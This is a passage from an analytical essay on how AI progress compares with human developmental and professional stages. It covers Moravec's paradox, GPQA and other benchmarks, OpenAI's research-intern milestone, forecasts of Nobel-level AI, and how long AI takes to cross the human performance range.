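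Hans Moravec used evolution to explain why perception and movement are harder to program than abstract reasoning. Natural selection has been improving animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does an enormous amount of processing without our noticing. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. We find it hard because evolution has had little time to improve it, and engineers can match us with comparatively simple programs. On this view, a task that feels easy to a person may require a great deal of computation.

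Moravec's picture of AI as a rising flood turned this into a rough forecast. He put chess and theorem proving in the foothills, well below locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. This predicted the order of events better than a child's progress through school would have. Computers mastered chess and then olympiad proofs while robots still couldn't do useful housework. But Moravec put conversation too high. ChatGPT could hold fluent written conversations more than two years before AI reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad.

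The evolutionary age of an ability doesn't reliably predict when AI will acquire it either. Vision is far older than mathematics, yet programs matched people on a well-known test of naming objects in photographs around 2015, a decade before the olympiad result. The supply of data is probably a better explanation. The internet contains billions of captioned photographs, so a program can learn to name a dog, but captions rarely mention which of two tangled lines passes over the other. People also write little about how to keep a grip on a wet plate, because readers already know how.

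Moravec's paradox is also easy to exaggerate, because people remember the surprising cases. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and proving a famous conjecture was long beyond nearly all people and every computer. To find out how much the difficulty of tasks differs between people and machines, researchers would have to choose a broad sample of tasks before they knew how AI would do on them.

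### Can the ladder be useful if no single age fits?

Aschenbrenner admitted that comparing AI with human intelligence was "difficult and flawed" but still thought it informative. Marcus (2024), in *AGI by 2027?*, replied the next day that GPT-4 did some things better than a smart high-schooler and some worse, but few reliably. Even if it had a robot body, he wouldn't hire it for jobs teenagers do, such as lifeguarding or restaurant work. He also said that Aschenbrenner had assumed his conclusion in drawing the chart's two vertical axes, since only his own choice connected a quantity of compute to a stage of school.

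In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) added that a high-schooler can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. Plotting people and models on the same axis hides such differences. This objection still holds up, and the studies of children's abilities support it.

The critics' predictions about progress have proved less accurate. Marcus wrote that no model in 2024 had surpassed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had surpassed the models of 2020. Kannegieter argued that language models couldn't reason, citing a best score of 43% on ARC-AGI-1, against a human average of 84%. By December 2024, o3 had beaten that average when given enough computation. Both critics were right that GPT-4 wasn't equivalent to a high-schooler, but anyone who inferred from this that AI would improve slowly would have forecast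 progress less accurately than Aschenbrenner did.

A list of AI's current failures goes out of date quickly. In January 2023, GPT-3.5 got a D on a midterm exam set by the economist Bryan Caplan, who then bet that no AI would get an A before 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later. Someone who thought of AI as a fast-growing student would have been less surprised than Caplan, even though the comparison is wrong in many other ways.

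The comparison with growing up fits academic subjects best, because later work builds on earlier work and exams are easy to check. In mathematics, AI advanced in roughly the same order as human students. GPT-3 could do only very basic arithmetic, GPT-4 could solve many high-school competition problems, models reached olympiad gold in 2025, and by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open research problems. This pace was somewhat faster than three years of schooling per calendar year.

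A plain chart of benchmark scores can also convey the speed of progress, and it doesn't suggest that the system can do everything else a person of a given age can. A defender could say that the ladder was only meant to convey speed, but Aschenbrenner also used it to go from "smart as a PhD" to a worker who could replace people in any remote job. He explained many of GPT-4's failures by saying that it was still hobbled and that the raw intelligence was mostly there. That makes the label very hard to disprove, because any failure can count as hobbling. It would be fairer to predict which failures a particular change will fix and by when.

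### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's leaders have also compared AI progress to the stages of a career. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). This timeline is more precise than a mental age because it names a job and a month for each stage.

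On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had met the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that in mid-August the research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, and a workday is eight hours, so each human workday was matched by about 25 hours of agent work, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

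Figures on success are more informative. From January to July, the agents succeeded more often on tasks of several lengths. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, although OpenAI cautioned that its computing supply had also grown significantly.

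None of this disqualifies the system as an intern, since human interns also need supervision. OpenAI announced the forecast eleven months in advance, and it came true by the company's own definition. This is weaker evidence than a correct outside forecast would be, because OpenAI set the target, worked toward it and judged the result by its own metrics, as Fortune (2026) noted.

The word "intern" also suggests more than the definition requires. Companies hire interns partly to see how much they learn over a summer, and a good one may come back as a researcher after several more years of training. OpenAI's definition covers only the tasks a system can do now, so meeting it doesn't show that the system has the judgment an intern needs to become a researcher, such as noticing that an experiment addresses the wrong question. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward the automated researcher,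 with a target of March 2028. That is about three months later than the end of 2027, when Aschenbrenner thought AI could plausibly be doing an AI researcher's work.

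## What does a "PhD-level" score tell us about later abilities?

The last stage on Aschenbrenner's chart was the PhD, and people who say AI has reached it usually point to GPQA scores. But universities award PhDs for original research, which GPQA doesn't test. Anyone who expects a model with a PhD-level score to do research must assume that exam scores and research ability go together in AI as they do in people.

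### An exam that people can't look up

Rein and colleagues built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in each field. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the right field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions where they later recognized a mistake. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they could use the whole web and spent over half an hour on average.

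Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. If someone knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, the score is $s = k + (1-k)/4$, which gives

$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

By this rough measure, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts 53%. GPT-4, which scored 39%, knew about 19%.

A typical physics question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and four possible energy gaps, and asks which gap is wide enough to tell the states apart. A physicist can use the uncertainty principle to calculate that the energy of the shorter-lived state is uncertain by about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. Only one of the four gaps is larger. Answering the question takes knowledge of physics, but the calculation is only a few lines long and the answer is already known.

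Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question was included only if both experts answered it correctly and no more than one of three outsiders did. The original experts can't provide a fair human baseline for Diamond, because any question that an expert got wrong was left out.

The new experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored just under 70%, according to a news report reposted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. In September of that year, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, was the first model to beat such experts. It averaged 77%, but its scores varied widely by subject, with 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. If the experts scored about 70% in every subject, o1 clearly beat them only in physics.

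| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond, as run by Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95% |

Vals AI stopped testing new models for its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, the source of these figures, because the scores had reached their ceiling. On September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was still in first place with nine wrong answers, and fewer than five questions separated the top ten models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.1, though it costs about a seventh as much per token. By then, forecasters could no longer use the exam to tell which of these models was more capable.

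### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam, with questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), their paper in Nature, describes the process. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and the organizers rejected it if the models answered correctly. About 13,000 questions passed this test out of more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers cut these to a public set of 2,500. About 41% are mathematics. Others ask how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, or which syllables of a psalm end in a consonant in a medieval tradition of reading Hebrew.

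The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were very low, partly because the organizers had removed questions that models could answer. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%. GPT-5 reached 25.3%, and by October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 61.4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*. The paper that introduced the exam lists scores for models only. "Expert-level" describes the difficulty of each question, and no single person could serve as the baseline for the whole exam because its subjects range from hummingbird anatomy to Hebrew phonology.

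*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) separates questions that mainly require reasoning from those that mainly require knowledge in a refined version of the exam. Opus 5.5 scored 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%. Much of the remaining room for improvement is therefore in recalling obscure facts, which a researcher would look up.

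The organizers wrote that a future high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but wouldn't by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

### Altman, Hassabis and Fortnow on the label

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman called it "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". OpenAI had been more careful about o1 a year earlier, when it said only that the model was better at some problems that a person with a PhD should be able to solve.

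Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense a month after the launch. According to Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*, Hassabis accepted that models had some PhD-level abilities but objected that they weren't capable in general, since they could still make simple mistakes in counting and high-school mathematics if a user put the question a certain way. He also said that they couldn't spot a pattern in one subject and apply it to another, as great scientists do.

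In Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed a testable definition of the term: the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many PhD programs check this with an oral exam on a list of papers, so he questioned GPT-5 about two recent papers with opposite results on whether Dijkstra's algorithm, a classic method for finding shortest paths, is optimal. Fortnow thought GPT-5 would probably have passed. But he had never got a language model to make real progress on an open question, and he concluded that such models couldn't replace PhD students who do research.

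Fortnow's readers suggested stricter definitions. One would use the label for a system that could write a thesis under an adviser's direction, asking sensible questions along the way. Another thought GPT-5 was as insightful as a good PhD student in any half-hour conversation, but couldn't stay with one problem for the months it takes to produce a paper. GPT-5 was therefore PhD-level in September 2025 by Fortnow's definition but not by theirs, even if they all agreed about what it could do.

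Hassabis's complaint about simple mistakes still partly applied in November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google paper, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered every variant correctly on every try in only 85.8% of groups.

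Kelly and colleagues picked questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so these rates exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Most errors were in interpreting images. Still, an employer would expect someone with a PhD to count the mugs correctly every time.

### What a high score goes with in people

A chemist who does well on GPQA has usually spent years in a laboratory, where she has chosen projects, seen most of them fail, and learned to distinguish a surprising result from one caused by contaminated equipment. A model can learn what GPQA tests from text and practice questions, so its score is no better evidence of these skills than the surveying model's exam mark was of its ability to do fieldwork.

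One of Fortnow's readers made a similar point about oral exams, which work well for people because people can't remember a great deal of material without understanding it. If a model can do that, passing the exam is weaker evidence that it understands.

The human scores on GPQA are also evidence against treating the exam as a measure of research ability. Working scientists missed about a third of the questions in their own fields, yet they could do research. GPT-5 missed about a seventh of the Diamond questions, but Fortnow couldn't get it to make progress on an open problem, so it must have lacked something other than the ability to answer such questions.

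Developers of benchmarks often don't check whether a score measures what they want it to. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences:

| What the benchmark's paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured that ability | 53.4% |
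| Took questions from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The counts are approximate, since pairs of experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately well.

Bean and colleagues also show how a good exam for people can mislead when a model takes it. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that students can work with by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle larger numbers. A teacher can reasonably ignore this gap because a student who understands the method can use a calculator for larger numbers.

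The difference between human-level and human-like systems also helps explain why the "PhD-level" label misleads. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) call a system human-level if it gets as many answers right as people, and human-like if it also shares their doubts and patterns of error. A GPQA score can show that a model is human-level on the exam, but a forecaster who infers research ability from it is assuming that the model is human-like in other respects too.

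Ying and colleagues found that a benchmark's official answers can be a poor guide to how people would answer. They gave items from nine benchmarks to 117 participants, who agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On one test of whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. But these benchmarks covered matters such as humor and morality, where people reasonably differ, so the result is more a reason to be careful with the phrase "human-level" than to distrust GPQA's chemistry answers.

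### From exam questions to famous conjectures

Despite these objections, AI did go on to do major research. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about a century of continuous work for one agent. The human contribution is disputed.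 The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, on November 20. He worked with Anthropic's model Claude and guided the approach until, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

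It took 20 months to get from o1 outscoring PhD experts to the Erdős result, and 26 months to get to the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who had predicted in September 2024 that a model with PhD-level scores would do original mathematics within two years would have been right. Fortnow's observation that models couldn't yet do it was accurate in September 2025 but out of date eight months later.

However, the exam was little help in making such a forecast. GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry, and o1 did best in physics, but the famous results came in mathematics, which the exam doesn't cover. Whether answers could be checked automatically was a better guide, as it had been for games and code. In mathematics, automatic checking also lets thousands of agents discard their own mistakes.

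GPQA didn't help with the timing either. The top score on Vals AI's leaderboard didn't rise between February and September 2026, the months in which the first two of these results appeared. Scores on mathematics exams followed the research more closely, but a student normally masters exercises before doing research, and here the order was different. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers. The model had already helped to solve open problems by then.

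"PhD-level" was too low a label for the models' ability in mathematics, since hardly anyone with a PhD has solved a problem as famous as these. The same models may still deserve a lower label in other sciences. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 expert-checked research tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra completed 63% of them and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 13%. Yet an earlier version of DeepSeek's Flash model had scored 90% on GPQA Diamond.

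### Can models judge which research is worth doing?

Alpöge and OpenAI already knew which problems they wanted to solve. Most researchers also have to decide what to work on, which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. Scientists call good judgment about these decisions "research taste".

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had them pick the better one in each. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs, luck could easily move a score by five points. Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that two models scored near chance and one below it.

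TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model could lose points for preferring a proposal that would have worked better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by running the experiments. The model under test decides what to try but never writes the code. A second model, the same one in every run, carries out each experiment on a single H100 AI chip and reports the result. The first model then plans another experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing. The eight tasks include choosing text for pre-training and making a model resist hostile prompts.

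Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They paid them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours first, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main measure is a ratio of computing time:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{hours the model needs to reach it}}$$

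The score used is the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert finishes with that score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, at about one-thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the best of a few experts, but perhaps only slightly. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how quickly they reached them, had doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate had not increased. Both trends come from the same runs, but a forecaster who extended the first would expect far faster progress than one who extended the second.

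AI beat the experts on TasteVal but did poorly on TASTE. These results are consistent because the tasks differ. TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on and a score after each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to check and give quick feedback, and they warn that this may overstate progress. In TASTE, the model has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it, which is closer to what a PhD student does when choosing a thesis topic.

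### Similar exam scores, very different business advice

GPQA also doesn't test judgment about business decisions. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked 47 experienced professionals to write 413 questions based on European business cases they knew first-hand. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover. A model solved a question if experts rated its answer at least 3 out of 5 on average and found that it covered at least 60% of the checklist.

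Vals AI had tested most of the same models on GPQA Diamond, which makes it possible to compare the results:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | EuroExec questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.2% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.4% | 34.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.6% | 21.1% |

The top four models scored within about three points of one another on GPQA but up to 30 points apart on EuroExec, where the model with the best GPQA score came last of the four. Five models are too few to measure a correlation, but GPQA would have been a poor guide for choosing a business adviser from these four.

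The comparison with people is less reliable. Arnal and colleagues report that human experts solved 92.4%, but this covers a subset of 33 questions, and the experts who answered them had also written the questions and the checklists, so they knew which points the graders would look for. The question writers had also revised each question, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model could cover no more than 60% of the checklist. Both choices widen the gap between human and AI scores.

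Other experts ranked the answers without knowing which came from people, and they put the human answer first 74% of the time. This is fairer evidence, but it applies only to questions that the professionals had made difficult for a model, and the models had no tools or company files. Sovrano AI, the company behind the study, concluded that AI fell well short of professional standards. The results support a shortfall for the models it tested, but they don't establish its size.

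In November 2026, a test on ordinary office work gave a similar result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

### Anthropic's forecast of Nobel-level AI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had written in an essay that they could also do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone on a task for days or weeks. A developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

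"Nobel-level" has the same weakness as "PhD-level", since it could mean knowing as much as a prizewinner or doing prizewinning work. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (autumn 2025), Ryan Greenblatt replaced it with outcomes that people could check. He defined powerful AI as AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote scientific work at any given company in most fields, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. He would count Anthropic's forecast as wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

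Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He took Anthropic to mean roughly 50%, though its statements varied between "we expect" and "could". His main reason was that progress would have to be much faster than existing trends. METR's measurements suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 16 hours, far short of replacing a research department. He also worked out what should happen along the way if Anthropic was right, including AI doing virtually all research engineering by December 2026.

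Progress has been faster than the trend Greenblatt relied on. In November 2026, METR reported that, on a newer and harder set of tasks, public models could complete half of those that take people up to 27 hours. But AI does not appear to have reached the December milestone. In September, OpenAI's research intern still often needed a person's help with tasks of several hours. Greenblatt's own, more modest forecast was that in early 2027 AI would usually complete a full day's engineering task alone and make research engineers about twice as fast.

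Anthropic's forecast has largely come true for mathematics. Amodei's essay gave proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI would do, and Claude helped prove one of the most famous, though a mathematician guided it. The forecast also covers most other disciplines and the everyday work of a capable employee, where results from TASTE, Terminal-Bench-Science and Epoch's office tasks count against it. But these tests used public models, and developers have stronger ones that outsiders can't examine. Greenblatt foresaw this difficulty and thought employees of AI companies would be the first to know whether AI could do their research without them.

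## How long does AI take to pass from beginner to best human?

To predict when AI will be brilliant at something it already does passably, a forecaster has to estimate how much work remains. Yudkowsky argued that very little does. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, he draws intelligence as a line that runs from a mouse to a chimpanzee, then to the "village idiot" and Einstein, who almost touch, and then continues far to the right. He says the gap between those two people looks enormous to us because we deal socially only with other people. But both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either of theirs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

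Yudkowsky's essay gives no dates, but Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) shows the kind of forecast that follows from it. If AI reached a mouse's level in 2020 and a chimpanzee's in 2030, it might reach an average person's on January 1, 2040, and Einstein's the next day. Bostrom's time scales instead cover the period from human level to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to his book, his "slow takeoff" lasts decades or centuries and his "moderate" one lasts months or years.

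If AI moves along Yudkowsky's line at a steady pace, then

$$\text{years to cross the human range} = \text{years to reach the bottom of it} \times \frac{\text{width of the human range}}{\text{distance below it}}$$

If AI takes 50 years to reach the bottom of the human range, and that range is a fiftieth as wide as the distance below it, AI should cross the range in a year. This assumes that engineers take equal amounts of time to cover equal distances in brain design.

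### Decades for games, three years for photographs

AI Impacts looked up when programs first performed as well as a human beginner and when they first matched the best people, or the best people whose scores it could find.

| Task | Years to reach beginner level | Years from there to the top | Dates of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | About 4 | About 38 | 1956 to 1994 |
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 | 1957 to 2006 |
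| Go | Under 19 | Over 30 | Before 1987 to 2017 |
| StarCraft | About 0 | About 20 | 1998 to 2018 |
| Naming objects in photographs (ImageNet) | At least 14 | 3 | 2012 to 2015 |

Only the photographs fit the argument, because there AI took a long time to reach beginner level and then a short time to go from beginner to best human. In chess and StarCraft, programs played like beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, and then needed decades to match the best players.

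The dates behind these estimates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which are based on players' results against one another. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest human rating ever is 2882. The paper measures from 1957, when a program was rated about 800 according to an unsourced chart in one of Moravec's books, to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902. That is 49 years. Ending instead with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 gives 40 years. Starting instead from another unsourced chart, which shows a machine already above 1000 in about 1950, gives 56. The checkers dates are no more certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia, and its end date is when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, who then withdrew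 because he had cancer.

For Go, the choice of endpoints matters far more. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, counts from 1987, by which time informed guesses suggest programs were better than beginners, to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. Alexander had earlier counted 19 years, from 1997, when the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, to AlphaGo's defeat of the champion Lee Sedol. But as late as September 2015, no program had beaten any professional in a fair game, so progress from that level to beating Lee took six months. Somebody who followed only professional matches would have seen a sudden leap, although programs had been improving for thirty years.

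Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. That date is also for the original StarCraft, while AlphaStar won at StarCraft II, which came out in 2010. If programs could beat beginners at the sequel from its release, that crossing took only about eight years. AlphaStar's opponent was a strong professional, but not the world's best. Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won by controlling the game with more speed and accuracy than any person could, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right. With a stricter speed limit, the crossing could have come later.

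The time for photographs is short partly because the human range is narrow. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the untrained baseline was five people, whose median score was 81% with five guesses per picture. The trained baseline was one person, who had an error rate of 5.1% after learning many of the categories and practicing on a few hundred images. A chess player needs far more practice than that to go from a rating of 800 to 2800. The three years also depend on who counts as a beginner. They are counted from a 2012 program that scored 84.7%, which beat the median of the five untrained people but not the best of them, who scored 89%.

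When AI passes human experts can also depend on which kind of error matters. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compares programs with eye specialists at detecting the disease in photographs of the retina. A 1996 program caught 88.4% of cases, more than the specialists' average of 82%, but it correctly cleared only 83.5% of healthy eyes, while the specialists cleared 95%. Google's 2016 program caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson says AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, although the two programs are twenty years apart.

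### Why similar brains play such different chess

A reader of Alexander's post offered a good explanation for the slow, steady climb in chess. Early programs searched possible sequences of moves, and the number of sequences multiplies with each extra move. Suppose that looking one move further ahead takes six times the computation, and that computers double in speed every two years. Programs can then look one move further ahead about every five years, so exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in how far ahead they look.

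On this account, the 49 years in chess depended on how fast computing grew as well as on the distance between a beginner and a champion. If computing doubles every two years, it doubles about 24 times in 49 years. Effective compute for language models has recently grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, according to the measurements Alexander used to judge the biological anchors report. At that rate, 24 doublings take seven years. Chess programs also gained from better algorithms, so they needed more than 24 doublings of effective compute, but the same human range can still take decades in one period and years in another.

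AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes the idea that people with similar brains must have similar abilities. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest cover a mile in a quarter of the time mediocre ones take. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it much worse, but adding a random part wouldn't necessarily make it better. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so we should expect people's abilities to vary a good deal whether or not it is hard to build a better mind. The narrow-range argument therefore fails Bartha's first condition. Similar brains don't reliably go with similar performance even among people, so we can't use that similarity to predict how quickly a machine will get from one person's level to another's.

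Yudkowsky could answer that chess is a poor test of an argument about general intelligence. Alexander suggested that a brain shaped for other purposes plays chess the way a powerful computer does sums on a calculator built inside the game Minecraft, with hardly any of its power going to the sums. Beginners may therefore play almost as badly as possible, which would explain why the first chess programs already matched them. Alexander noticed that driving doesn't fit this explanation, because it uses abilities the brain does have built in, yet in 2017 self-driving cars still seemed to him to be stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

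AI Impacts used the games to forecast that AI takes "on the order of decades" to get from low to top human performance at a narrow skill. It warned that most of its examples were board games and that general intelligence might behave differently.

### Crossings since 2020

Language models have crossed some ranges of human skill much faster than that. On GPQA, they went from scoring slightly above skilled outsiders to scoring above experts with PhDs in about a year and a half. On ARC-AGI-3, they went from scoring under 1% to outscoring the typical successful player in six months, with the help of OpenAI's adapter.

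Forecasting world events is less like an exam. On the platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. Ben Wilson (December 2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring, but a year earlier it had been 20 points. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems also took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI systems and had never been won by an AI.

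The 20 points measure how far AI was behind professionals in spring 2025, not how it compared with an ordinary person who had never made a careful forecast. The Metaculus comparison therefore times only the last part of AI's progress from beginner to best human, like the six months in Go. But the end point is demanding, because combining ten professionals' forecasts cancels out some of their mistakes.

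In mathematics, GPT-3 could do only very basic arithmetic in 2020, and Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. AI therefore took about six years to go from a young schoolchild's level to a result the best mathematicians had failed to prove. A forecaster who relied on AI Impacts' board games would have expected this to take decades, while one who took Alexander's illustration literally would have expected it to take a day.

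Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, but said it was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, which would be about five years. I think this is a fair defense of the picture, at least for mathematics, since researchers worked for decades before a language model could do sums and then needed only a few more years. But programs had proved simple theorems since the 1950s, and counting from them, the crossing took about seventy years. The defense also doesn't support the practical warning that people drew from the picture, because six years is enough time to notice what is happening, while a day would not be.

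### Are crossings really getting faster?

A list of finished crossings from beginner to best human will make recent ones look fast even if nothing has changed, because slow ones that began recently are still under way. If AI reached beginner level at a task in 2022, a list made in 2026 can include that task only if the crossing took four years or less. The crossing in chess took 49 years, and not enough time has passed for one that long on any task AI took up this century.

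People also choose which tasks to time. Another of Alexander's readers pointed out that nobody holds contests between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets or at political glad-handing. We compare the two only where both have a chance. Four of the five case studies listed in AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* are games, which have ratings, champions and long records. The list omits arithmetic, although machines overtook people at it almost at once. It also omits housework, because robots have not yet matched the best humans and there is no end date to record.

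Still, there are reasons to expect some real acceleration. Effective compute grows faster than it did in the decades of computer chess, and one language model can progress from beginner to best human on many tasks at once, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Measuring the acceleration would require tracking a fixed list of tasks and including those on which AI has not yet reached the level of the best human, as medical researchers include patients who are still alive when a study ends.

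### "Human level" as a share of everyone alive

The baselines in these cases are very different groups, from a few researchers and their friends to a world champion. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole world's population instead. They rate test questions on 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge, and tie the level $L$ of a question to the share $p$ of all people who would answer it correctly:

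$$L = -\log_B p$$

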